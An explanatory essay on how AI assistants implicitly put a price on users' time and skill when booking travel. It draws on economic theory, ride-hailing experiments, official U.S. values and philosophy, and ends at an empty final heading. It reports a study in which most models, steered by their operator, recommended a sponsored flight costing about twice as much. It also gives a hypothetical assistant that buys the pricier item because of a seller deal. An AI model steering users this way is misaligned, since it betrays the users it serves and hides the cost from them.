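# How AI assistants value users' time and skill, and whose values should decide

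## How a decision made for a user contains a price for their time

An AI assistant is an AI system, now usually built on a language model, that advises a user or acts for them. The first assistants mostly answered questions, but many now carry out tasks that cost money. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that the travel site's agent can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Some sellers don't accept bookings from AI agents. United Airlines has banned them from booking its flights for travelers, saying they pose security risks and could violate federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

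Some errands require an assistant to weigh a user's money against their time and effort. Users seldom say how much they would pay to save time, so an assistant that completes the errand without knowing this puts a price on their time. It may also have judged their skill, if it didn't ask because the user seemed unlikely to give a useful answer. Both judgements affect what the user pays and how much say they have, and people disagree about whose values the judgements should reflect.

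### The flight example

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant to book a flight and gives only the date and destination. Two flights fit. The direct flight costs $120 more than the connecting one and arrives three hours sooner. The flights are otherwise alike.

Let *v* be the dollar value of an hour to this user. The direct flight costs $120 more and saves three hours, which are worth 3*v*. The two flights are equally good when 3*v* = 120, so *v* = 40. The value of time at which two options are equally good, here $40 an hour, is called the breakeven valuation. It equals the extra price divided by the hours saved.

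| Worth of an hour to the user | Worth of the three hours | Extra fare | Better flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $60 | $120 | Connecting, by $60 |
| $40 | $120 | $120 | Neither |
| $60 | $180 | $120 | Direct, by $60 |

Whichever flight the assistant books, it puts a price on the user's time, even if it never computes a figure. Booking the connection treats the user's hour as worth $40 or less, and booking the direct flight treats it as worth $40 or more. Simple rules also set a price. An assistant that always books the cheapest flight would not spend one dollar to save three hours, so it values an hour at nothing. One that always books the fastest flight sets no upper limit on the price of an hour. The assistant can hand the choice back to the user, but reading itineraries also takes time, and someone still has to decide how many to show.

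A single booking gives only an upper or lower bound on the hourly value an assistant places on a user's time. Suppose an assistant rejects a direct flight that saves three hours when it costs $120 extra, but accepts it at $90 extra. It then values the user's time at between $30 and $40 an hour. By observing many such choices, researchers estimate fairly closely values that nobody wrote into a system.

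A mistake costs more the further the user's hourly rate is from $40. For a user who values an hour at $38, the three hours are worth $114, so wrongly booking the direct flight wastes only $6. For the users at $20 and $60, the wrong flight wastes $60. The assistant only needs to know whether the user's rate is above or below $40 to choose the right flight.

### Terms

An implicit valuation is an unstated rate of exchange between goods, such as minutes and money, that a decision assumes. The value of time is the money a person would give up to save an hour in a given situation. The situation is part of the definition because the same traveler may pay much more to save an hour on the way to a funeral than on the way to a beach.

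Economists distinguish willingness to pay, the most a person would pay to gain something, from willingness to accept, the least they would take to give it up. Willingness to pay applies when a user holds the connecting ticket and considers upgrading to the direct flight. Willingness to accept applies when the user holds the direct ticket and the airline offers $120 to move them to the connection. The two amounts can differ even though both cases involve the same three hours.

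A default valuation is the value an assistant places on a user's time when the user hasn't given one. Such defaults are older than language models. Google Flights sorts results by "Top flights" unless the user picks another order, and its help page describes this as the best trade-off between price and convenience. The page lists some of the factors, including duration, number of stops and changes of airport, but not the dollar value placed on an hour. Users can sort by price instead, which treats their time as worth nothing, or by duration, which treats any time saved as worth any price.

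### The parts of the decision

Besides the price of an hour, the assistant must also estimate how much time the user would save, which the timetable may not show accurately. If the direct flight lands at an airport an hour further from the user's destination, the saving shrinks from three hours to two and the breakeven valuation rises from $40 to $60 an hour. The user who values an hour at $60 then has no reason to prefer the direct flight. For a user who values an hour at $50, the two hours are worth only $100, so an assistant that knew this rate exactly but relied on the timetable would book the direct flight and waste $20.

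An assistant must also choose whether to ask first. *UserBench* (2025), a test environment for assistants, includes a session in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 helps a simulated user fly from Los Angeles to New York. The model asks whether the user would prefer a shorter journey "even if it costs a bit more" or a longer one that saves money. This is the right tradeoff to ask about, but "a bit more" doesn't set a price for the time saved, so a user could say yes with $30 in mind and be charged $120. Questions also take up the user's attention, so an assistant that asks about everything uses up the time it was supposed to save.

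A decision made for a user also depends on how far the assistant trusts the user's judgement. A coding assistant that changes a file without asking because the user seems to be a beginner is acting on an estimate of their skill. Such estimates may affect which users are asked anything at all. *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models as coding assistants for four types of simulated user. The type with clear requirements but limited coding knowledge received the fewest questions. The researchers attribute this to the user's requests needing less clarifying and to the user being unable to answer questions about code. Both are sensible reasons not to ask, but the second is a judgement of competence, and if it is wrong, the user loses a say in the decision. Whether acting on such a judgement is paternalism is as much a philosophical question as an engineering one.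 Paternalism here means, roughly, putting one's own judgement in place of another person's, for that person's good, on a matter that is theirs to decide.

The last part is who may set the rate. Unlike the other parts, it is not settled by a better estimate. An assistant could know exactly what an hour is worth to the user and still lack permission to spend $120 based on that knowledge.

### Where the rate comes from

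The most direct source for the rate is what the user says. A user who tells the assistant to pay up to $30 for each hour saved has settled the flight example in favor of the connection. Most people are less exact. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes experiments that gave shopping agents short user profiles, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user is willing to pay more for a better product." Such phrases indicate whether to spend more or less but not by how much, so the model fills in the amount. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that changing the prompt configuration can greatly shift the willingness to pay implied by a model's travel choices. A user who mentions a tight budget may therefore change the rate by much more than they intended, or by less.

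An assistant can also infer the value of a user's time from past choices. In a flight task from *Value of Information* (2026), the model sees earlier rounds in which a user picked one of three flights, and must infer the user's preferences to choose in a new round. This reverses the breakeven valuation. A user who once paid $90 extra to save two hours valued an hour at $45 or more on that occasion, which would favor the direct flight now. The inference fails if an employer paid for the earlier trip.

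When an assistant knows nothing about a user, it can use the population's average value of time. Transport planners do this when they decide whether a new road is worth building. An average suits that decision because the road serves everyone at once, whereas a booking serves one person. If half of all users value an hour at $20 and half at $60, the average is $40, which is wrong for every user. At that rate the assistant has no reason to prefer either flight, and whichever it books for everyone will leave half of them $60 worse off.

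Training can give a model a rate for trading money against other benefits that nobody chose. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models the same hotel bookings, built from 179 real properties in New York City, with no user preferences and no instructions except to choose. Kireyev then fitted a statistical model to each one's choices to estimate the weight it gave to price, guest reviews and other features. The ratio of the review weight to the price weight, scaled to a $250 room, gives the dollars a model would spend for one more point on a ten-point review scale. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, this amount ranged from $68 to $1,071. On identical tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night, and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393. Models from the same family also differed. GPT-5.4 would spend $107 for the extra point, while GPT-5.4 Nano,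 the smallest model in that family, would spend $500.

These figures concern quality rather than time. The dollar amounts changed when Kireyev changed the prompt's format, although the ranking of the models largely held. Prices for time also vary between models. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) and *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) both found this for an hour's wait.

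AI agents don't always favor lower prices when users haven't stated a preference. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents without stated preferences consistently leaned towards lower-priced options in shopping tasks. But the models in Kireyev's hotel tasks were willing to pay more for an extra review point than the range found in studies of human bookers, so the lean seems to depend on the model and the task. Five of Kireyev's 28 models had no usable preference and chose the first hotel listed in 88% to 100% of cases, so whoever set the order of the list largely decided the tradeoff for the user.

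Finally, the company that deploys the assistant can set the rate through its instructions to the model. Google states that its partnerships with airlines and travel agencies do not affect how it ranks flights. Advertising may give other companies a reason to choose differently, and OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. In an experiment on 23 leading models in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), the operator gently steered the assistant towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. The paper also tested four short requests that users could add to protect themselves. The most effective one made sponsored recommendations 47 times less frequent across ten open-source models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. A user who suspects such steering can therefore override it with a short request.

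### Wrong, hidden and unauthorized rates

The rate an assistant assigns to a user's time is wrong when it differs from the user's own, and better information about the user would correct it. If the assistant values an hour at $60 and the user values it at $20, the assistant books the direct flight, and the user pays $120 for saved time that is worth $60 to them.

A rate is hidden when the user cannot tell which one the assistant applied. The user at $60 who gets the direct flight has lost nothing on this trip, but cannot tell when the same rate produces a bad choice on the next one. Work on incomplete preferences suggests that models tend to leave such assumptions unstated. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked four models to compare bundles of items for a person whose ranking of the single items was known. In some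 pairs neither bundle beat the other item by item, so the ranking could not show which one the person would prefer. The two flights are similar, since one wins on price and the other on time. On almost every such pair, all four models favored the bundle whose best item ranked higher, even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. Few responses flagged this rule as an assumption. Offering "not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks, but on one of them it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer when the question could be settled.

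A rate is unauthorized when the party that set it had no right to. A user's silence does not by itself make a rate unauthorized. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with human agents, whom the law allows some discretion when their instructions are incomplete. In its example, a human agent must send a document overnight for no more than $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. If the mail has been unreliable lately, the agent may reasonably pay the extra $20. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded their authority and may owe the difference. By analogy, a user who hands over a booking without comment has probably accepted some judgement about time and money, within limits that the user would recognize.

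An agent also has a legal duty of loyalty, which means acting for the benefit of the person they represent. Suppose that a travel company sets its assistant's rate at $60 an hour because it earns a commission on direct flights. The company might publish the rate, and some users might happen to value an hour at $60, but the company still chose the rate for its own benefit. Riedl and Desai caution that software is not an agent in the full legal sense, since it cannot face penalties as a person can, but they argue that AI agents for online commerce should still meet a standard of loyalty. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $425 and at $450 and buys at $450, because the company behind the assistant has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

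## How economists put a price on an hour

If a user hasn't said what an hour of their time is worth, an assistant could use a figure from economics, such as the user's wage or an average that a government applies to all travelers. Economists have worked out when the wage is the right figure, and they have used millions of real choices to measure what people give up to save time. Their results suggest that such a figure can be far from what a particular user would pay to save an hour.

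### A budget of money and a budget of time

A three-hour play with a $50 ticket costs the playgoer more than $50, because they could have earned money in that time. For someone who could have earned $30 an hour, the full cost is $140. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, built these lost earnings into the economic theory of how people choose.

In Becker's model, a household combines goods with its own time to produce what it wants, such as meals or trips. It picks the combination that brings the most satisfaction, or utility. Two budgets limit the choice. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *W* the hours worked, *H* the hours spent on everything else, *T* the total hours available and *V* any income from other sources.

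- Money budget: spending on goods = *wW* + *V*
- Time budget: *W* + *H* = *T*

A person can turn time into money by working longer, so Becker merged the two budgets. The time budget gives *W* = *T* − *H*, and putting this into the money budget gives:

spending on goods + *wH* = *wT* + *V*

The right-hand side, which Becker called full income, is what the person would have if they worked every available hour. On the left, each hour away from work costs *w*, just as each good costs its price. On this account, the connecting flight in the earlier example costs its fare plus three extra hours at the traveler's wage, so anyone who earns more than $40 an hour should fly direct.

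Economists can also derive the value of time while keeping the two budgets separate. Suppose a person has already made the best use of their money and their hours. Let *λ* be the utility that one more dollar would add, and *μ* the utility that one more hour would add. Mathematicians call these numbers Lagrange multipliers. Paying *m* dollars for an extra hour leaves the person equally well off when *λm* = *μ*, so the value of an hour is *μ*/*λ*. If another hour would add 60 units of utility and another dollar would add 2, the person would pay up to $30 for the hour. The units of utility cancel out, so nobody has to measure utility itself.

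### When an hour is worth the wage

An extra hour of work brings in *w* dollars, which add *λw* to the person's utility. It also uses up an hour worth *μ*. The work may be pleasant or unpleasant too, so let *e* be the utility of the working hour itself, which is negative for someone who dislikes the job. A person who can choose their hours keeps adding work until the gain equals the loss, which happens when *λw* + *e* = *μ*. Dividing by *λ* gives:

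*μ*/*λ* = *w* + *e*/*λ*

The value of time therefore equals the wage only if *e* is zero. Take someone who earns $30 an hour but would pay $8 to escape the tedium of the last hour. Their net gain from working that hour is $22, so that is what a free hour is worth to them. If they instead enjoyed the work, and the enjoyment was worth $8 to them, a free hour would be worth $38. Sanson (2007), in *DeSerpa's Time Allocation Model*, points out that Becker's model excludes liking or disliking work from utility, which amounts to setting *e* to zero.

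The equation also assumes that people can choose their hours. A salaried employee who saves an hour usually can't sell it to their employer. If they would work longer at their current wage, a free hour is worth less to them than the wage, and if they would rather work less, it is worth more. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016), a fixed working day makes the wage an approximation at best.

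Becker expected the price of an hour to vary over the week. Time often costs less in the evenings and on weekends, when many firms are closed, though it may cost more for workers who get premium pay then. He cited a shipping line that included a weekend in every five-day crossing to Europe and advertised this as saving businessmen time. An assistant that valued time spent on a Saturday flight at the user's weekday wage would miss this difference.

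### The value of escaping an unpleasant hour

An extra hour of free time can have a different value from an hour less of waiting. Jara-Díaz, in *On the Goods-Activities Technical Relations in the Time Allocation Theory*, traces this distinction to the economist Allan DeSerpa. In 1971 DeSerpa proposed a model in which people care directly about how they spend their time and activities have a minimum length. For example, a soccer match takes 90 minutes, and a passenger can't shorten a scheduled flight.

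Let *κ* be the utility a person would gain if the minimum length of an activity fell by an hour. Let *s* be the utility of spending that hour in the activity, which is negative if the activity is unpleasant. In the simplest version of the model:

*κ*/*λ* = *μ*/*λ* − *s*/*λ*

DeSerpa called *μ*/*λ* the value of time as a resource, meaning what a person would pay for an extra hour in the day. He called *κ*/*λ* the value of saving time in an activity, meaning what a person would pay to move an hour from that activity to something else. Saving an hour is worth more than gaining an extra one if the activity is unpleasant, and less if it is pleasant. DeSerpa defined leisure as any activity to which people give more than the minimum time. Nobody would pay to lower that minimum, since they could already stop sooner.

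The better booking depends on the value of saving time on that particular trip. Suppose a traveler values an extra hour in the day at $35, and the connecting flight adds a three-hour layover. If they could read in comfort during the layover, and would value that at $10 an hour, avoiding it is worth $25 an hour, or $75 in total. If they would have to stand in a crowded terminal, and would pay $10 an hour to be spared the discomfort, avoiding it is worth $45 an hour, or $135 in total. If the connection is between $75 and $135 cheaper, it is the better choice in the first case and the direct flight is better in the second, even though the traveler's wage and the timetable are the same. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that the value of saving time can even be negative, as it is for people who would pay to spend longer on a cruise ship or a steam railroad.

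Becker's approach can handle the same cases differently. As Sanson explains, Becker would count a meal that someone enjoys cooking at home and the same meal in a restaurant as two different commodities. A comfortable layover and a miserable one would also be different commodities. Under either approach, the wage alone does not determine the price of an hour.

Jara-Díaz adds a term to the equation because activities also use up goods. A traveler with a long layover may have to buy a $15 airport meal that they would otherwise have skipped. The direct flight then effectively costs $105 more instead of $120, and the breakeven valuation falls from $40 to $35 an hour.

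### Measuring the value in taxi and ride-hailing choices

Nobody can observe *λ* or *μ*, so economists infer their ratio from choices. In stated preference studies, people answer questions about hypothetical trips, and they may predict their own behavior badly. Revealed preference studies use real choices, but other factors can distort the results. On a ride-hailing app, for example, high demand tends to raise both prices and waits, and people seeking rides at those times may be unusually eager to travel.

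Goldszmidt, List and colleagues got around this problem in *The Value of Time in the United States* (2020) by randomly varying prices and waits on the ride-hailing app Lyft. Their first experiment ran for eight weeks in nine cities in the winter of 2015–16. Each rider saw normal or longer waits, combined with lower, normal or higher prices. The system lengthened waits by skipping the nearest drivers, which added about 1.6 minutes on average. A second experiment in 2017 varied only the wait. Across both experiments, 3.7 million customers in 13 cities opened the app and saw a price and a wait a total of 14.8 million times.

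In these experiments, a 10% longer wait cut ride requests by about 0.4%, while a 10% higher price cut them by about 5.9%. Riders therefore reacted to a 10% longer wait as they would to a price rise of about 0.7%. On a $14 ride with a three-minute wait, this would make the extra 18 seconds worth about ten cents, or roughly $20 an hour. The researchers' own average was $19.38 an hour in 2015 dollars, which was about 75% of the mean after-tax wage and about equal to the median.

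The value of time was also 50% higher at peak commuting times than off-peak, 10% higher on weekdays than on weekends, and 20% higher in city centers than in suburbs. Riders valued each extra minute more as the wait grew longer. The experiments added only minutes, so they give little basis for pricing a three-hour layover. The researchers assume that a minute of waiting is worth the same as a minute in the car, and they know of no study that has tested this. DeSerpa's distinction gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since some riders waited at home while answering email. For this reason, Goldszmidt and colleagues suggest that their figure may be a lower bound on the value of time in less comfortable situations, such as being stuck in traffic.

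The Lyft experiments mainly estimate averages, but *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of time for individual riders, using 1.9 million requests on Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. Nearby drivers bid for each trip, and the rider usually sees up to four offers with different prices and waits. Each choice puts a bound on the value of the rider's time. Many riders used the app repeatedly, so the researchers could look for lasting differences between them. Some drivers habitually bid more than others, and which drivers are nearby is largely chance, so the researchers could use this variation to separate the effect of price from that of demand.

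The researchers give the average value as $13.21 an hour in their introduction and $14.05 in their detailed results. The top quarter of riders valued an hour about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter. Riders who were sensitive to waits but not to prices valued an hour at $22.76 on average, while those who were sensitive to prices but not to waits valued it at $4.91. Time and place mattered less. The average was $16.09 from late morning to early afternoon and $12.50 in the evening. Lasting differences between riders explained by far the largest share of the variation, and observable facts about a trip did not account for those differences.

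The Prague average was also well above the city's average wage of about $9.50 an hour. Taxis are expensive, and riders who answered a survey by the platform earned $15.23 an hour on average, so the gap doesn't mean that people there value time at more than they earn. A rate based on the city's average wage would have been too low for many taxi riders.

### Who gains when a platform knows the rate

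Knowing how much a person values their time is useful to whoever sets the prices they pay. In Prague, drivers set the prices through their bids, and the platform took a 10% fee. Buchholz and colleagues used their estimates to simulate what would happen if the platform itself set prices on the city's most common evening route.

In the first simulation, the platform set prices without considering differences between riders. Its profit nearly tripled, drivers' profit fell by 76%, and consumer surplus, the difference between what riders were willing to pay and what they paid, fell by a third. Most of the harm to riders therefore came from the platform's power to set prices, before it used any personal data.

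The researchers then let the simulated platform use each rider's sensitivity to both price and waiting. Compared with the previous simulation, the platform's profit rose by about 8% and drivers' profit by 13%, while consumer surplus fell by about 2% overall. Still, about 62% of riders gained, because the platform lowered prices to attract people who would otherwise have declined the ride. Surplus nearly tripled for the riders most sensitive to price and waiting and halved for the least sensitive.

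The platform could also charge everyone more for a faster pickup, without using anyone's history. In the simulation, this earned the platform about 95% of the extra profit it could make by knowing each rider's sensitivity to waiting. Riders as a group were also slightly better off than when prices didn't depend on waiting times.

An assistant that learns its user's value of time holds similar information. The user who values an hour at $60 gains $60 from the direct flight, but if the airline learns that rate from the assistant, it can raise the extra fare from $120 towards $180 and take most of the gain.

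### Official values

The U.S. Department of Transportation sets the value of time as a share of income when it appraises roads and other projects. For personal trips, it divides the median household income in 2015, $56,516, by 2,080 working hours to get about $27.20 an hour. For business trips, it uses the median wage plus benefits, since the employer pays for the traveler's time and could have used it for other work. Air and high-speed rail passengers get higher values because a 2001 survey found that air travelers had higher incomes.

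| Type of travel | Share of hourly income | Value of an hour in 2015 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Local, personal | 50% | $13.60 |
| Waiting, walking or standing on a local personal trip | 100% | $27.20 |
| Intercity by road or conventional rail, personal | 70% | $19.00 |
| Air or high-speed rail, personal | 70% | $36.10 |
| Road or conventional rail, business | 100% | $25.40 |
| Air or high-speed rail, business | 100% | $63.20 |

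These are the values in the 2016 edition. The department's method raises the dollar amounts as incomes grow and leaves the shares unchanged.

The department assigns the same value to time spent on all local personal travel, whether the traveler is commuting or shopping, and whatever they earn. It considers the evidence on income too uncertain to justify finer adjustments, apart from whether it would be fair to value richer people's time more highly. Waiting counts double on local trips because people dislike it more than sitting in a vehicle, which is an application of DeSerpa's distinction. The department also uses the same value per minute however long the trip, because a project's total benefit adds up many small savings that nobody could assess one by one. The Lyft finding that riders place a higher value per minute on avoiding longer waits suggests that this simplification is not fully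 accurate.

The department acknowledges that the choice of values remains partly arbitrary. It lists official or recommended values for commuting by car in seven European countries, which range from $6.77 an hour in Sweden to $18.52 in Spain, in 2008 dollars. It also states that its values are for appraising government projects and cannot predict how many travelers would choose a given route. The number would depend on how values vary across the population and how many people are close to switching.

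### The flight example at each rate

An assistant could apply any of these estimates to the choice between the two flights, where the direct flight costs $120 more and saves three hours.

| Estimate | Value of an hour | Worth of the three hours | Better flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prague average | $13.21 to $14.05 | $40 to $42 | Connecting, by $78 to $80 |
| Lyft average | $19.38 | $58 | Connecting, by $62 |
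| Prague riders sensitive to waits but not prices | $22.76 | $68 | Connecting, by $52 |
| U.S. official value, personal air travel | $36.10 | $108 | Connecting, by $12 |
| U.S. official value, business air travel | $63.20 | $190 | Direct, by $70 |

The official value for personal air travel fits the example best, since the others come from taxi rides or apply to business trips. It is also the closest to the $40 breakeven, so small changes can reverse the result. If household income rose by 11%, the official value would pass $40 and the direct flight would become the better choice, so an assistant using the 2015 figure could book a different flight from one using an update. The department considers anything from 60% to 90% of income plausible for personal intercity travel, which for air travelers is roughly $31 to $46 an hour, a range that includes the breakeven. If the assistant treated the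 layover as waiting and applied the 100% share, it would value an hour at about $52 and book the direct flight.

The Prague results suggest how far one traveler's rate can be from the average. Suppose air travelers differ about as much as the Prague riders do, so that the bottom quarter value an hour at about $19 and the top quarter at about $68, compared with the official $36.10. An assistant that used the official value would book everyone the connection. Compared with taking the direct flight, each traveler in the bottom quarter would be $63 better off, and each in the top quarter would be $84 worse off.

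A larger study would not solve this problem, because more sessions would make the average more precise without changing how much people differ. The Lyft average is already quite precise, with a standard error of only $1.39.

An average is more useful when the breakeven valuation is extreme. If the direct flight cost $600 more, it would be worth it only to someone who valued an hour at $200 or more, far above every estimate in the table. If it cost $15 more, the breakeven would be $5 an hour, and even the Prague riders who cared most about price would be close to indifferent. The average is least reliable for choices near the middle, such as the $120 difference, where reasonable people would disagree about which flight to take.

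In those cases, a user's own past choices are better evidence than the average, because the differences between Prague riders were large and lasting. But a personal average still combines urgent trips with relaxed ones. Buchholz and colleagues show that their data can be used to estimate separate values for trips that end close to the start of an hour, when riders are more likely to have an appointment. Even with a user's whole travel history, an assistant would still need information about whether someone was expecting the user when the flight landed.

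## What a single price per hour leaves out

An assistant that works out a user's value of time from one purchase and applies it to the next assumes that the user has a fairly stable rate. The rate may vary with the situation, as in DeSerpa's model, but the same hour in the same situation should have one price. Psychology experiments suggest that people can put quite different prices on the same hour, depending on what they got for it.

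### Spending time and spending money

In *Spending Time versus Spending Money*, Okada and Hoch (2003) asked 360 undergraduates to imagine getting a restaurant dinner for two and a pair of athletic shoes, one for $50 and the other for four hours of data entry. In a pretest, students were willing to do that much work for $50, or $12.50 an hour. Some participants read that the purchases turned out very well, and others that they turned out very badly.

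The students then valued the four hours at an average of about $82 after a good outcome and $57 after a bad one, or over $20 an hour compared with under $15. Okada and Hoch argue that people can adjust the value of their time because they are unsure what else they would have done with it, whereas a dollar has much the same uses everywhere. This adjustment also softens disappointment. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was 4.4 points lower after a bad outcome than after a good one when students had paid money, and 3.3 points lower when they had spent time.

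To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the study with an invented currency. The gap in satisfaction was 4.55 points when the exchange rate was fixed. It fell to 3.85, closer to the 3.15 for time, when the rate was volatile, which made students less sure what they had spent. So if an assistant asks a user after a trip what the saved hours were worth, the answer may partly reflect how the trip went.

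In another experiment, 363 students stated the most money they would pay, and the most minutes of data entry they would do, to enter various lotteries. The three lotteries below all pay $100 on average. Dividing the average bid in dollars by the average bid in hours gives an implied value of an hour.

| Lottery | Average bid in money | Average bid in time | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
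| 80% chance of $125 | $34.27 | 110 minutes | $18.64 |
| 50% chance of $200 | $33.67 | 128 minutes | $15.76 |
| 20% chance of $500 | $28.68 | 154 minutes | $11.15 |

As the risk rose, students offered less money but more time. A traveler who waits at the airport for a cheap standby seat takes a similar gamble, and an hourly rate inferred from ordinary bookings might not predict that choice.

Later studies disagree about risk. Festjens, Bruyneel and colleagues (2015), in *Time-based versus money-based decision making under risk*, found that people had similar risk preferences for time and money, although they valued losses of the two differently. *Eliciting Prospect Theory When Consequences Are Measured in Time Units* found that participants' loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain, was weaker for time than for money.

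Averages may also hide differences between a person's attitudes to time and to money. Diecidue (2020), in *Risking time is like risking money for the representative individual*, measured how 131 people valued gains and losses of time and money. The average results for the two were very similar, but a person's attitude to one hardly predicted their attitude to the other. For an assistant, how a user handles money may therefore be a poor guide to how they handle time. People also differ more from each other in their attitudes to spare time than to money, according to Abdellaoui, Gutierrez and Kemel (2018).

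Past spending can distort choices too, through the sunk cost effect, which is the tendency to stick with something because of what one has already put into it. In a 2001 study by the marketing researcher Dilip Soman, students imagined holding a theater ticket and a ticket to a rock concert that they would enjoy more. They had put more into the theater ticket. When they had spent money on the tickets, 61.7% chose the theater anyway, but when they had spent hours of work, only 4.8% did. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated the study with 821 American adults and found a smaller difference in the same direction, 48.2% against 13.3%.

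Soman's second scenario did not replicate as well. Participants chose between finishing a rocket engine and designing a solar-powered pump, after learning that last year's winner of the same competition had also worked on a rocket engine.

| Share choosing the rocket engine | Nothing spent on it yet | Money already spent | Time already spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soman | 24.0% (money version), 19.0% (time version) | 55.1% | 20.4% |
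| Petrov and colleagues | 10.9% (money version), 7.1% (time version) | 31.0% | 34.5% |

Soman's students ignored the time they had spent, but the participants in the replication did not, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that people let go of lost time more easily than lost money. It does give an assistant a reason to be careful about inferring the value of a user's time from past choices. For example, a user who takes an inconvenient flight because they already have a nonrefundable ticket reveals little about what an hour is worth to them.

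### Whether pricing an hour spoils it

Soman also found that teaching students about the economic value of time made them more prone to the sunk cost effect for time. Petrov and colleagues found no such effect, though they used a short reading passage instead of a class. People who think of their time as money may also enjoy it less.

DeVoe and House (2012), in *Time, money, and happiness*, ran three experiments on whether putting a price on time changes how much people enjoy it. In the third, 145 people recruited online either calculated their hourly wage from their annual income or multiplied random numbers. Everyone then listened to a pleasant piece of music, and some in each group received an extra 50 cents for listening. The payment increased enjoyment only among people who had calculated their wage. The researchers attributed this to impatience, since people who have just calculated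 what their time is worth may feel that unpaid time is being wasted.

Connors, Khamitov and colleagues (2016), in *Time, Money, and Happiness*, repeated the third experiment twice with the original materials, on 266 and 254 people, and did not get the same result. In the first attempt, the payment increased enjoyment only among people who had not calculated their wage. Unpaid listeners who had calculated it gave the music an average enjoyment score of 72, compared with 64 for those who hadn't, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The second attempt found no significant effects. Connors and colleagues suggest that the original finding may have been due to chance, or that online study participants had become too familiar with such tasks by 2014.

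Quoting an hourly rate to a user might change the experience that the rate is supposed to measure, though the evidence for this is weak. An assistant can easily avoid this risk by describing a direct flight as "$120 more, three hours sooner" without mentioning $40 an hour. The user gets the same information without a suggested rate that could sway their answer. An hourly rate is more useful for comparing several flights that save different amounts of time.

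### Hours that people would not sell

Someone waiting in a queue might gladly pay $20 to save an hour. The same person would probably be offended if a stranger offered them $500 to leave a dying parent's bedside an hour early, and a higher offer might not persuade them.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains such reactions by arguing that people value goods in different ways as well as to different degrees. An hour saved from a queue is valued for its use, so a person can exchange it for anything equally useful. An hour with a dying parent matters as part of loving the parent, and treating it as something for sale would express the wrong attitude. Some psychological findings fit this view. *Time, Money, and Subjective Well-Being* (Mogilner, Whillans and Norton, 2018) reports that people think how they spend their time reflects who they are more than how they spend their money does.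 People also often prefer to donate time even when donating money would do more good. These findings show that time has personal meaning for people, but they don't show that no sum of money could match it.

Joseph Raz made a related argument about incommensurability, which he defined as the case where neither of two options is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a user has two job offers. One pays $12,000 more a year but takes 300 more hours, which the user would otherwise spend with their children. The breakeven valuation is $40 an hour, as it is for the flights. After thinking hard, the user finds neither job better. If the jobs were equal, raising the higher salary by $100 would make that job better. But the user may still find neither job better after the raise, which would mean the jobs were not equal.

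Raz concluded that such options cannot be compared. He also held that refusing to put a price on a friendship is part of being a friend. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues from the same kind of case that the options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her view, they are similar in overall value but differ so much in kind that tossing a coin would be the wrong response.

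The result of the $100 test has other explanations. Villiger (2026) notes in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that some philosophers think one option really is better and the person doesn't know which, while others think "better" is too vague to settle the case. If the user just doesn't know which job is better, an assistant could help by finding out more about them, but more facts wouldn't settle the choice if the jobs are on a par.

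In most flight bookings, a user who hesitates over paying $120 more for a direct flight would probably choose quickly if the difference were $100 or $140. But if the direct flight gets them to the hospital before a parent dies, a $20 change is unlikely to matter.

### Whether a past choice is a reason for the next one

An economist can reply that people often trade such hours for money. Adults with dying parents go to work, and some take a cheaper flight home and arrive later. Each of these choices puts a bound on the hour's price, whatever they would say about pricing it. Refusing to name a figure doesn't avoid the tradeoff, and may only make their choices less consistent.

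This arithmetic is correct, and it supports using a single rate where hours are interchangeable. Suppose someone pays $30 to skip one half-hour queue and, the same afternoon, refuses to pay $5 to skip another that is just as tedious. Paying to skip the second queue instead of the first would have taken the same time and saved $25. Here the rate implied by one choice is a good reason to reconsider the other.

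The argument fails when one hour can't substitute for another. A woman who pays $900 extra to reach her father three hours sooner values those hours at $300 or more each, but that gives her no reason to pay $300 to avoid an hour in a supermarket queue. She could also reasonably refuse $400 to leave his bedside an hour early, though that is more than the rate she paid. An economist can account for this by giving each situation its own rate and by separating willingness to pay from willingness to accept. But an assistant then has to know what an hour is for before it knows which rate to use, and it can infer little about her next purchase from the earlier one.

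What the implied rate means also depends on how we interpret expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Villiger distinguishes two interpretations. In the one more common in economics, a person's preferences come first and need no further justification. A rate derived from past choices then only summarizes them, so it may help predict the next choice but can't justify it. In the other, utilities are real psychological states that explain what people prefer. A rate could then be a reason to choose one flight over another, but only if the user really values time that way, and a few bookings may not be enough to show this.

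### Where an assistant's calculation helps

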